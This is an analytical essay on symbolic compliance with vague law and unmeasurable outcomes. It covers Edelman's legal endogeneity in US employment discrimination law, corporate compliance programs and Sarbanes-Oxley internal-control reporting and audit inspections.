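Noisy evidence can still be useful. Under what Holmström calls the informativeness principle, an additional signal is worth using if and only if it provides information about what the agent did that the other signals do not. His example is burglary insurance where precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes. The insurer should make the customer bear part of the cost of any burglary, but should not charge more for a larger loss, because the size of the loss gives no further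 information about the precautions. By the same reasoning, an auditor learns nothing from a third binder of policies if a careless firm could produce it just as easily. A log of past alarms and what the staff did about each one is more informative if a firm without working controls would find it hard to fake.

### Calculation or sincere copying

The firm in the example deliberately gives up substance for documents when documents bring a larger gain. The organizations Meyer and Rowan describe can end up with the same thick files and neglected work by copying accepted practice in good faith. Finding thick files and little substance is therefore not enough to tell which account is right.

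The two accounts are partly compatible. Economists usually take m as given, while Meyer and Rowan explain why outsiders reward structures that nobody has checked. But the accounts differ on what would change a firm's behavior. A calculating firm responds to changes in its gains and costs, whereas a sincere firm might respond to good evidence that its procedures do not work. A larger fine might only make the sincere firm copy the accepted practice more carefully.

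One way to tell strategic compliance from sincere copying of accepted practice is to see whether behavior follows the chance of detection. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air monitors run only one day in six, on a predictable schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days. The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days because pollution fell temporarily on monitored ones. The drop was concentrated in periods of high pollution, when cities were at greater risk of violating the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. People who sincerely copied accepted practice would have no reason to pollute less on those days.

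*Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), by the US Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General, reports a similar pattern. Fine-particle pollution was about 9 percent higher on average when monitors that run one day in three were offline than when they were running. The agency published the monitoring schedule on its website. The inspectors recommended restricting access to it but said their results did not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site.

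Researchers could detect these differences because satellites gave them a second measurement that did not depend on the official monitors. No such measurement exists for an outcome like fairness, so researchers would have to look at how firms respond to other changes. If a regulator stopped asking for a document, a calculating firm would soon stop writing it unless it was useful, while a sincere firm would be more likely to continue. Calculation would also lead the firms at greatest risk of a fine to adopt a procedure first, whereas copying would spread it among firms that share advisers or hire from one another, whatever their risk. A more direct test would be to show managers privately that their training program does not work. If they kept it unchanged because outsiders still accepted it, that would point to calculation.

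Firms probably depart from their policies both deliberately and without planning to. In the multinationals that Crilly and colleagues studied, managers departed from policy deliberately where they knew much more than outsiders about the firm's practices, and their actions depended on how they saw their interests. Where outsiders made conflicting demands, the departures were unplanned and depended on how far managers agreed about what was expected of them.

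That finding suggests that each account should fit a different kind of decoupling best. Calculation explains policy–practice decoupling more easily than means–ends decoupling, because a manager who skips the quarterly access checks can weigh the time saved against the risk that an inspector will notice. A manager who does every check faithfully cannot knowingly trade away a result that she cannot measure.

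## How vague law becomes policies and offices that courts accept

Managers must respond to a law that requires fairness even if they cannot measure it. In the United States after 1964, employers mostly copied one another, on the advice of personnel specialists and lawyers. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, spent much of her career studying where that advice came from and how judges treated the resulting policies and offices. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) brings that research together.

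In her account, Congress passes an ambiguous statute, and professionals tell employers what it probably means. Employers set up policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, largely by copying one another. The people who run these structures come to treat legal rights as one management problem among others. When an employee sues, the employer points to the structures, and judges increasingly accept them as signs that the employer treats people fairly.

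Edelman called this process legal endogeneity. If she is right, courts learn what compliance is by looking at the structures organizations create, so they cannot easily correct the symbolic ones. Most people picture law as coming from outside an organization, which then obeys it or does not, and that picture leaves out the organization's influence on the courts.

### A statute with an undefined word

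Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. *Organizations and Law*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, notes in its summary of Edelman's early work that the law does not clearly define "discriminate". A factory that refused to hire Black workers was obviously discriminating. But another factory might fill its vacancies by asking its current workers, nearly all of them white, to recommend their friends. It could end up hiring hardly any Black workers without anyone intending that, and in 1965 its personnel manager could not have looked up whether this was illegal.

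The Supreme Court partly clarified what Title VII required in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). It held that, even without intending to discriminate, an employer may not require diplomas or test scores that disproportionately exclude Black workers unless the requirements are related to the job. By then Title VII had been in force for almost six years, and employers had already had to decide how to comply.

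In a 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, Edelman argued that employment discrimination law left employers room to decide for themselves what compliance meant because it was ambiguous, regulated procedures more than results, and was weakly enforced. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which administered the law, could investigate complaints and try to settle them, but it could not sue employers until 1972.

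Edelman then used a nationwide survey of 346 organizations to study when they had created rules against discrimination and offices for equal opportunity. Edelman estimated, for each year, the chance that an organization without such an office would create one, and how that chance varied with the organization's characteristics. Organizations close to government tended to create these rules and offices first, and others followed.

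That order of adoption does not show why organizations acted. An organization under public scrutiny has more to lose from looking indifferent to civil rights, so a calculating manager there would act early. A sincere manager there would also act early, having heard sooner and more often what a decent employer was expected to do. The dates also do not show what the new offices did.

### Professionals and the size of the risk

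Most employers learned about discrimination law from specialists such as personnel managers, consultants and lawyers, who had a reason to make the legal risk look large because it made their services more valuable. They could also exaggerate the risk in good faith. A lawyer who warns a client too little may be blamed when an employee sues, but nobody is likely to notice if she warns too much.

*Professional Construction of Law* (Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger, 1992) examined what journals for personnel managers and lawyers had written about wrongful discharge suits, in which a fired employee claims that the firing was unlawful. It found that the journals made the danger to employers look considerably greater than the courts' decisions justified. The journals also recommended remedies, many of which their readers provided for a living.

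The market for such remedies grew large. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) cites an estimate that US companies were spending $200 million to $300 million a year on diversity training. More than 5,000 diversity trainers and consultants were at work in 1995, and some personnel managers received up to thirty brochures a week from them. This industry had a financial interest in how employers understood the law, though these figures don't measure whether its products were useful.

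Besides selling individual products, the advisers made employers' procedures more alike. Two employers who had never heard of each other could end up with nearly the same grievance procedure because they had read the same journals or hired the same consultants. A judge who saw that procedure in case after case might think many employers had independently judged it to be sound, although most of them had relied on a few shared sources.

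### A claim that became true

In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999) followed one structure, the internal grievance procedure for discrimination complaints, through the whole process. They looked at what the personnel profession wrote about these procedures, when organizations adopted them and how federal courts treated them.

Personnel writers recommended the procedures partly as a way to protect employers in court. Court decisions offered little support for this advice at first, but employers adopted the procedures anyway. Judges later began to give employers credit for having them, which made the advice more accurate.

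The article's subtitle calls grievance procedures a "rational myth", in Meyer and Rowan's sense. Edelman and her coauthors also explained how the myth can come to benefit employers. The procedures imitated courts, with written complaints, hearings and sometimes appeals. Judges therefore found them familiar, and an employer that had such a procedure seemed to believe in due process.

A procedure can spread among employers without anyone finding out whether it reduces discrimination. Suppose 20 percent of employers adopt one on their advisers' word alone, and every 10 percentage points of adoption makes courts favorable enough to persuade another 5 percent of employers. The first 20 points then bring in 10 more, those bring in 5, and adoption eventually reaches 40 percent. If every 10 points persuaded another 8 percent, every employer would end up with the procedure.

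This feedback also complicates the economic model of a firm that divides its effort. In Edelman's account, a firm's gain from documents depends partly on how many other firms already have them, so firms that sincerely copy a useless procedure can create a reward for calculating firms that adopt it later.

Grievance procedures are only one case, and the fact that they spread before courts accepted them does not prove that their spread caused the acceptance. Judges might have come to favor them for other reasons, such as not having to hear complaints that companies resolve internally. The procedures may also help an employee in weeks, when a lawsuit would take years.

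### From rights to management problems

The person inside the company who runs the new procedures usually works for management. Edelman uses the term "managerialization" for recasting legal duties in terms of management goals such as efficiency or risk reduction.

For *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), Edelman, Erlanger and Lande interviewed people who handled discrimination complaints inside organizations. These handlers tended to understand civil rights law as a general standard of fairness, much the same as good management. They wanted to restore smooth working relations and often treated discrimination claims as ordinary managerial problems.

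Suppose a Black nurse complains that her supervisor gives her the worst shifts because of her race. The hospital's complaint handler talks to both, concludes that they do not get along, and moves the nurse to another ward with better hours. The nurse may be happier than she would have been after a lawsuit. But nobody has decided whether the supervisor discriminated, and if two more Black nurses complain about the same supervisor next year, the hospital may have recorded only three personality clashes.

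The same approach can help people the law does not protect. If the supervisor had given a white nurse bad shifts out of personal dislike, Title VII would not have helped her, but the complaint handler could still have moved her. Managerialization can therefore extend fair treatment beyond what the law requires while making it less likely that anyone will identify discrimination.

The way managers talked about diversity changed in a similar way. Edelman, Fuller and Mara-Drita (2001), in *Diversity Rhetoric and the Managerialization of Law*, studied writing about diversity in management periodicals. Some writers extended the idea beyond categories such as race and sex to include differences in communication style and dress. They often justified diversity by its benefits to the business. An employer persuaded by that argument has a reason to recruit fairly even if no regulator is looking. But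 that reason weakens when fairness costs money, and a company that defines diversity broadly can meet its commitment by recruiting people with different personalities while neglecting race and sex.

Managerialization also changes the meaning of risk. Title VII is supposed to reduce the risk that an employer will discriminate, but a personnel office may be more concerned with the risk that an employee will sue. Although the two risks often go together, a procedure that discourages valid complaints reduces the risk of a lawsuit without reducing the risk of discrimination.

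### What the Supreme Court accepted

In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), Mechelle Vinson said that her supervisor at the bank had sexually harassed her for years. The bank argued that it was not liable because it had a policy against discrimination and a grievance procedure, which she had not used. The Supreme Court considered these facts relevant but refused to treat them as automatic protection. The policy did not specifically mention sexual harassment, and the procedure apparently required Vinson to complain first to the supervisor she was accusing.

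Twelve years later the Court gave such structures a defined place in the law. It decided *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* on the same day in June 1998. Both cases concerned harassment by supervisors, and together they established a rule with several steps:

1. An employer is in principle liable when a supervisor creates a hostile working environment for an employee.
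2. If the harassment led to a tangible action such as dismissal or demotion, the employer has no defense based on its procedures.
3. If there was no such action, the employer can escape liability by proving two things. It must have taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and the employee must have unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it offered her or to avoid harm in some other way.

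The Court said that courts could consider the need for a policy with a complaint procedure when judging an employer's care, though it did not require one in every case. It added that an employee's unreasonable failure to use such a procedure would normally be enough to prove the second element. Any competent lawyer would conclude that an employer should have a policy and a complaint procedure, as personnel journals had recommended years earlier.

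Judges can still examine whether a policy works under this rule, as *Faragher* shows. Beth Ann Faragher had been a lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton, Florida. The city had a policy against sexual harassment but had not distributed it to its beach employees, and the Court held the city liable. In *Ellerth*, the employee knew about her company's policy but had not complained under it. The Court sent that case back so the company could try to prove its defense.

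The second element of the defense causes more trouble because employees who expect retaliation stay silent, and their silence becomes part of the employer's defense. The word "unreasonably" is meant to protect employees who have good grounds for staying silent, but lower courts have often held that a general fear of retaliation is not enough. An employer can therefore benefit from the distrust that makes its procedure ineffective, if the judge does not look closely at why employees distrust it.

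### A thousand federal opinions

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, since a few prominent cases cannot show how ordinary judges behave.

"When Organizations Rule" distinguishes three ways a judge can treat a structure such as a grievance procedure. She refers to it if she mentions it, finds it relevant if she considers it in deciding whether the employer discriminated, and defers to it if she infers from its presence that the employer complied, without asking whether it works. By these definitions, the Supreme Court in *Meritor* found the bank's procedure relevant but did not defer to it.

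The distinction matters because a judge has good reasons to discuss an employer's procedures. If an employee says that her company ignored her complaints, the judge almost has to mention the complaint procedure. The judge may even rule for the employer because of it, after hearing evidence that the company investigated promptly and disciplined the harasser. Only deference, in which a symbol takes the place of an inquiry, is close to what the theory predicts.

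Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred more over time. The sample ends about eighteen months after *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, so it mostly covers the period before the Supreme Court told judges to consider such structures in harassment cases. The study therefore supports the idea that the practices spread first and the doctrine followed.

Although deference to compliance structures rose, its average level was low in a 2008 draft of the article. If deference had risen from 2 percent of opinions to 8 percent, for instance, it would have quadrupled but still been absent from 92 percent of them. But a percentage of all opinions can understate the importance of deference, because a judge can defer only when the employer has a compliance structure to point to. If 40 percent of opinions mentioned one, deference in 8 percent of all opinions would mean deference in 20 percent of the opinions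 where it was possible.

Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal theory required a ruling on an unobservable feature of the organization. The second result is the most direct evidence available that unmeasurable outcomes encourage symbolic compliance.

The obvious example is the employer's intent, the central question in disparate treatment cases. In a disparate impact case like *Griggs*, the employee can begin with figures, such as the percentages of Black and white applicants who passed a test, and a grievance procedure gives the employer little help in disputing them. The procedure looks much more useful in a disparate treatment case, as evidence of what kind of people run the company and whether they would have acted out of prejudice.

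The comparison is valuable because so much else stays the same. All the opinions came from federal courts ruling on employment discrimination, while the legal theories differed in how much the judge could observe. The theories also differed in other respects, such as the kinds of employee who used them, so this was not an experiment. It is still better evidence than a comparison of two unrelated regulatory programs, such as employment law and food safety law, which differ in many ways besides how easily an inspector can measure the results.

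### When a judge should trust a procedure

A judge can reasonably rely on a structure as evidence of fairness if fair employers are more likely to have it than unfair ones. Suppose 60 percent of fair employers have a grievance procedure and 20 percent of unfair ones do. A judge who starts out thinking an employer is equally likely to be fair or unfair should become 75 percent confident that it is fair when she learns it has the procedure.

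If she also sees a memo that an unfair employer is twenty times as likely to have written as a fair one, her confidence should fall to about 13 percent. The procedure is still equally strong evidence, but the memo outweighs it. A judge who reasoned well would therefore let procedures decide cases more often when intent was hidden and no such memo existed. To that extent, the pattern in the federal opinions is compatible with sensible judging.

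The rise over time is harder to explain that way. Once consultants have sold the procedure to almost everyone, perhaps 95 percent of fair employers and 90 percent of unfair ones have it. Learning that an employer has it should then raise a judge's confidence that the employer is fair only from 50 percent to about 51 percent. Because a structure becomes weaker evidence as it spreads, judges should have relied on it less over time, but they relied on it more. They could have been right only if the structures had become more effective over the same years, or if judges had started out giving them too little weight.

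With the same figures, lacking a procedure would become fairly strong evidence of unfairness. Only 5 percent of fair employers would lack one, compared with 10 percent of unfair ones, so an employer without one would have a one in three chance of being fair. Even a manager who thinks the procedure is worthless then has a good reason to adopt it, which makes its presence even less informative.

Nobody can easily prove that a judge who deferred to an employer's structures reached the wrong result. A researcher would have to know whether the employer had discriminated, and the judge deferred because that was hard to know. Edelman and colleagues argue that the law loses force when structures count as compliance "even in the face of discriminatory actions". Readers can see that the judge gave the structure too much weight when the opinion describes such actions, but usually not when the only dispute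 is about a manager's motive.

The finding about plaintiffs without clout suggests a problem with how courts judge grievance procedures, since an employee's lack of influence does not make a procedure work better. But such an employee may have a weaker lawyer, or no money to find former colleagues who could testify that the procedure was a sham. The judge would then hear only the employer's description of it. Better funding for plaintiffs might reduce that kind of deference even if judges' views about procedures did not change.

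Published opinions are also an unusual selection of disputes. Most people who believe an employer has discriminated against them never sue, and most suits end without a published opinion. If lawyers know that judges accept a certain procedure, they may decline cases against employers that have it. Deference would then stop employees from suing, and a sample of published opinions would understate its influence. But judges may be more inclined to publish opinions that say something new, which would make deference look more common than it was in the years when accepting such structures was new.

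The mix of cases also changes. Suppose judges defer each year in 15 percent of cases about intent and 5 percent of others. If cases about intent grew from 40 to 80 percent of the total, average deference would rise from 9 to 13 percent, even though judges were deciding each kind of case as before. Comparing the same kind of claim across years would avoid this problem. Changes in procedure also affected which questions judges, rather than juries, answered in writing. In 1986 the Supreme Court made it easier for judges to dismiss weak cases before trial, and in 1991 Congress gave many discrimination plaintiffs the right to a jury.

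The theory also doesn't explain when symbolic structures might be effective. Catherine Albiston, a supporter of the theory who worked with Edelman on the study of federal opinions, raises this question in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019). The theory explains why employers adopt a structure and why judges accept it, but they could do the same with a structure that works. A judge who knew which diversity measures work, for example, could defer to those with much less risk of error.

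### Compliance programs and corporate crime

Krawiec argued that employment law was one instance of a much wider practice. In fields from environmental protection to health care, US law reduced or eliminated a company's liability if it had "effective" internal compliance structures. Her examples include corporate crime, where the reward is expressed as a number.

The federal sentencing guidelines for organizations start from a base fine, which depends on factors such as the seriousness of the offense and the gain or loss it caused. The judge then calculates a culpability score, starting at 5 points and subtracting 3 if the organization had an effective compliance program. The score determines the minimum and maximum multipliers for the base fine. With a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments, a score of 5 gives a range of $10 million to $20 million. A score of 2 gives a range of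 $4 million to $8 million, which is 60 percent lower.

The judge is considering the program because the company has already committed a crime. The guidelines therefore define an effective program as one that is reasonably designed, implemented and enforced so that it will generally work. Failure to prevent the offense does not by itself prove that the program was ineffective. That is fair, since even a very good program cannot stop every employee from breaking the law. But the judge then needs other evidence of effectiveness, and written procedures are the easiest kind for a company to supply.

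Krawiec argues that the signs of an effective compliance program are "easily mimicked" and that courts and regulators have difficulty determining whether a program really works, especially after the fact. A company that profits from illegal conduct can therefore set up a convincing program, continue as before and face a smaller penalty if caught. Its shareholders may not benefit, because managers can gain from the misconduct, for example through bonuses, while others bear most of the losses.

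A firm whose senior managers care about the law and reward people for obeying it may have little need for another training course. But someone at any large firm will eventually break the law, and the firm will be treated more harshly if its program is less elaborate than the industry standard, so it buys the course. Krawiec predicts both too little deterrence of companies that break the law and too much spending by companies that would have obeyed it anyway.

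She explains the result by comparing a statute to an incomplete contract. The parties to a contract cannot foresee everything, so they leave gaps and bargain over them later. Legislators also leave gaps, which people fill as the law is put into practice and enforced. Voters have mostly stopped paying attention by then, but companies and the compliance profession are still paying attention because they have the greatest stake in how the gaps are filled. Compliance advisers benefit especially from an interpretation that requires more compliance programs.

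A serious argument for sentencing credit is that a company that investigates its own employees may uncover evidence prosecutors can use against it, so without credit it may choose not to investigate. Krawiec cites the legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman among those who favored the mitigation provisions. She objects to rewarding compliance structures that courts cannot tell from imitations. Her objection would be weaker if the credit depended on something harder to fake, such as whether the company itself reported the crime.

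Krawiec supports her case with studies suggesting that internal compliance structures do not deter misconduct, but she does not claim that these structures are inherently bad. She believes most managers are committed to preventing violations and may use compliance structures to do so. She also limits her conclusion to one form of cooperation between government and business, and allows that others may work better.

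Later figures suggest that the sentencing discount itself was rarely the problem. According to the US Sentencing Commission, judges sentenced 4,946 organizations in the thirty years from 1992 and gave only 11 of them credit for an effective program. About 90 percent of the 4,946 had no compliance program. Most were small, so many were not the large companies Krawiec had in mind.

These figures do not refute her wider argument, because prosecutors can also consider a company's compliance program when deciding whether to bring charges, so a company with an impressive program may never be sentenced. If prosecutors were too easily impressed, the harm would be among the companies they did not charge, which are missing from sentencing statistics. The study of employment opinions has the same gap, because it does not include cases that lawyers never brought.

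### Three conditions in financial regulation

Krawiec returned to the subject in *Let's Talk* (2019), an essay on *Working Law* and the regulation of banks and markets. She took three conditions for legal endogeneity and symbolic compliance from Edelman's work: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries, meaning the lawyers and other professionals who interpret the law for those who must obey it. She considered all three especially prominent in finance. Ari Waldman made a similar argument about privacy law.

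*Let's Talk* says that banks and their advisers can influence a law even after it passes, by interpreting it and putting it into practice until regulators accept their version. People who worry about the influence of banks usually focus on lobbying, which happens before a law passes. But if the law is vague enough, reformers could defeat every lobbyist in the legislature and still lose when banks put it into practice.

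Bank capital rules can require a result that supervisors have no practical way to measure. Under the international standards known as Basel II, large banks could use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against operational risk, which includes losses from fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. The model had to estimate the annual loss that the bank would exceed in only one year out of a thousand. A supervisor relying only on one bank's record would need about 3,000 years without a larger loss to be 95 percent confident that the estimate was high enough.

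Since she could not wait, she had to judge the model by things like its documentation, its input data and the bank's review procedures. She could still learn a lot by pooling losses from many banks, which an employment judge cannot do with managers' motives. She could also go into the bank and question the people who built the model. Finance meets the second condition only in part, because the money lost in a fraud can usually be counted in the end.

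The Basel Committee, which sets these standards, decided in 2017 to replace banks' own operational risk models with a standard formula. The formula leaves banks and their consultants much less room to decide what compliance means, but supervisors cannot use it to determine whether a particular bank holds enough capital.

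## Sarbanes-Oxley: internal controls over financial reporting

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Six months later the telecommunications company WorldCom disclosed that it had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as investments. The same accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, had approved both companies' accounts. Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires public companies to report whether the controls over their accounts are effective.

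Nobody can directly measure how effective internal controls are, but when they fail, the published figures are sometimes wrong and someone may eventually notice. Researchers can then look up what the company said about its controls at the time. They can rarely check an employer's motives this way, because no later event reveals them.

### What executives and auditors sign

Internal controls over financial reporting are the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. For example, a company may require one employee to enter a new supplier in the payment system and another to approve it, so that no one acting alone can pay an invented supplier.

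Section 302 of the Act, in force since August 2002, requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to each sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have read the report, know of no material falsehood in it, and have evaluated the company's controls. Under section 906, an executive who willfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison.

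Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year and state whether they are effective. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also examine the controls and give an opinion on them, which is called attestation. The attestation requirement applies, roughly, to companies with at least $75 million of shares held by outsiders and at least $100 million in annual revenue. Many companies that have recently gone public are exempt from attestation for up to five years.

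Management cannot call the controls effective if they have a material weakness. Ge and McVay (2005) quote the definition then in force, under which a weakness was material if it created "more than a remote likelihood" that the company would fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement. A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would care about it.

A material weakness is therefore a chance of error, whether or not an error occurs. A company that lets a sales manager record her own sales without review has a weakness even if she is honest and every figure is right. An auditor can pick forty payments and check whether a second employee approved each one, but the approvals do not show whether that employee looked at the invoices. They also reveal little about what the staff would do if the chief financial officer told them to change an entry, as happened at WorldCom.

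Some of these failures are exposed when a company issues a restatement, which corrects accounts it has already published. Restatements often come years after the original accounts, and a company with very poor controls may never find its errors.

### Weaknesses that companies did not report

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts and whose misstatements could be linked to control weaknesses, so every company in the sample had a weakness to report. Only 32.4 percent had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong. The others had declared their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness fell over time.

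The share of all material weaknesses that go unreported may be lower than the two thirds found among restating companies, because companies that report a weakness may also fix it and avoid a restatement. For example, 100 of 200 companies with weaknesses might report them. If 10 of those 100 later restate, compared with 20 of the other 100, only a third of the 30 restating companies will have reported a weakness. The share could also be higher than two thirds if companies that admit a weakness search harder for errors. Rice and Weber say it is unclear whether their results apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement.

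It is hard to tell whether the silent companies were hiding their weaknesses or did not know about them. Companies that needed to raise money and companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work were less likely to report weaknesses, which suggests that they stayed silent deliberately. Large companies were also less likely to report, but their systems are complicated, so their weaknesses may have gone unnoticed. Companies that had recently changed their managers or auditors were more likely to report, perhaps because newcomers lose little by exposing a predecessor's mistakes.

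A company might still report a weakness if it expected punishment for keeping quiet. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found no sign of such punishment. They examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, of which 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand (Global Compliance News, *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire*, 2015). Penalties after a restatement were more likely for companies that had reported weaknesses than for those that had not. The American Accounting Association noted that this was true even where there was evidence of intentional misstatement.

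Rice and colleagues suggest that executives who have disclosed a weakness cannot later claim they didn't know about it. Companies that reported weaknesses may also have had worse problems, which would attract more lawsuits regardless of what they disclosed. But if the first explanation is right, larger penalties could discourage companies from reporting weaknesses. For example, a restating company might face a 30 percent chance of a $10 million penalty if it had reported a weakness and a 20 percent chance if it had not. Reporting then lowers its expected penalty only if it makes a restatement less than two thirds as likely, for instance because the company fixes the weakness. Doubling the penalty does not change that threshold, but it doubles the expected loss from reporting a weakness the company cannot fix.

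### Whether the accounts improved

The number of restatements is a poor measure of the Act's success. Restatements by US companies rose until 2006 and then fell. The rise could mean that better controls were uncovering old mistakes, and the fall could mean that accounts had improved or that people were checking them less carefully.

Studies of earnings have a similar problem. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Act companies relied less on accounting estimates to flatter their profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a profit target. An auditor can challenge an estimate but can hardly object to a smaller research budget. Because the study compares the years before and after the Act, it cannot separate the Act's effect from that of the scandals, which would have made managers and auditors more careful anyway.

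Comparing companies with and without attestation avoids that problem because the comparison covers the same years for both groups. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published figures for both groups in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to exempt more companies. The table gives the percentage of companies in each group that later made a material correction to their accounts for the year shown.

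| Companies | Attestation | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, generally at least $700 million of shares held by outsiders | Yes | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Medium-sized | Yes | 3.9 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Smaller | No | 4.6 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Recently public | No, in general | 31.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |

The exempt groups restated more often, but the companies are too different for the table to show that exemption from attestation was the reason. Many of the small companies have hardly any revenue and therefore simple accounts, so the narrow gap between the smaller and medium-sized groups could hide a larger effect of attestation. The 31.4 percent figure coincided with an SEC staff statement about a technical accounting question at companies set up to acquire other businesses. The table stops at 2023 because many corrections to the 2024 accounts were still to come.

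Peter Iliev (2010) compared small companies near the $75 million threshold that had to comply with section 404 early with similar ones that could delay. He found that compliance led to more cautious reported earnings, raised audit costs and lowered the value of small companies. Since the companies were of similar size, his comparison supports a causal claim better than the SEC's table does. But other studies the SEC reviewed found an unusual number of companies just below the threshold in those years. If companies chose which side of it to be on, the two groups were less alike than they seemed.

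A later rule change had a different result. In 2020 the SEC ended the attestation requirement for companies that it already classified as smaller companies and that had less than $100 million in revenue. A 2024 working paper by McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited compared newly exempt companies with others that still needed attestation. Many of the exempt companies stopped obtaining it, but the paper found no significant difference in the weaknesses that management reported or in the quality of the accounts.

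The two results are compatible. Iliev studied the first years of section 404, when many companies were examining their controls closely for the first time. The companies exempted in 2020 had already been through attestation, and their controls would probably decay slowly. Ordinary audits had also changed, and auditors now have to consider a company's controls even when they give no opinion on them. The 2020 study is good evidence that small companies can drop attestation without an immediate decline in the quality of their accounts. It is much weaker evidence about large companies, or about small ones that never had attestation.

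A 2011 SEC staff study found that auditors' testing generally led to the disclosure of deficiencies that management had not previously disclosed. Some managers may have left the search to the auditors because they knew the auditors would test the controls, so the study does not show what managers would have found on their own. The evidence on fraud is weaker, because although companies with ineffective controls have had more fraud later, dishonest managers could cause both the ineffective controls and the fraud.

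Investors appear to value the auditor's opinion. In a 2009 study that the SEC cites, the cost of equity, which is the return that shareholders demand, fell by about 1.5 percentage points on average at companies that had reported deficiencies and then received a clean opinion. For a company with $100 million of equity, that would be worth $1.5 million a year. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, found that audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 among 98 companies that had just lost their exemption. For a company of that size, attestation appears to be worth much more than it costs, even allowing for extra staff time. Yet fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies obtained it voluntarily in 2024. Perhaps only a company that has already admitted a problem gains so much from a clean opinion. Some managers may also prefer not to have the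 auditor examine their controls, even when shareholders would benefit.

### From checklists to judgment about risk

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors and inspects their work under the SEC's supervision. Its first standard on auditing controls, Auditing Standard No. 2 (2004), required auditors to trace every major class of transaction through the company's systems and to gather the principal evidence themselves. Companies complained that auditors were spending expensive hours on controls whose failure was unlikely to cause a material error. In May 2005 the PCAOB urged auditors to fit their work to each client's risks instead of using standardized checklists.

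Auditing Standard No. 5 replaced Auditing Standard No. 2 in 2007. The auditor now begins with the financial statements, identifies where a material error is most likely, and tests the controls that should catch it. At a software company that sells three-year contracts, the auditor might concentrate on when the company records revenue and do much less testing of travel expenses. The standard also allows auditors to rely more on work by the company's own staff.

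The new standard should reduce means–ends decoupling, because auditors no longer have to perform tests they know are pointless. It also makes their work harder to check, because inspectors now have to decide whether an auditor judged the risks well, not just whether she traced every class of transaction. Lighter testing may also have missed some weaknesses, which could partly explain why the share of companies reporting them fell in Rice and Weber's sample.

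### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Its inspectors review parts of selected audits at each firm. The most serious kind of finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means that the auditor signed an opinion on the accounts or the controls without enough evidence to support it.

The accounts may have been right even where the audits were deficient. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's association, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. That is reassuring, though some errors may not have surfaced yet. The deficiency rate therefore measures the quality of audit work and only indirectly the accuracy of companies' accounts.

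For the Big Four firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), the deficiency rate rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). It then fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. The rate for all inspected firms was 46 percent in 2023. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the latest figures, which come from 780 audits at 143 firms:

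| Audit firms | Deficiency rate, 2024 | Deficiency rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| US Big Four | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected less often | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

The improvement came while the PCAOB was under political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The PCAOB's budget was cut by 9 percent and its staff by about 5 percent, according to Canadian Accountant. The PCAOB also punished fewer auditors. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 cases about audit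 performance that the PCAOB completed in 2025 before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five under her acting successor.

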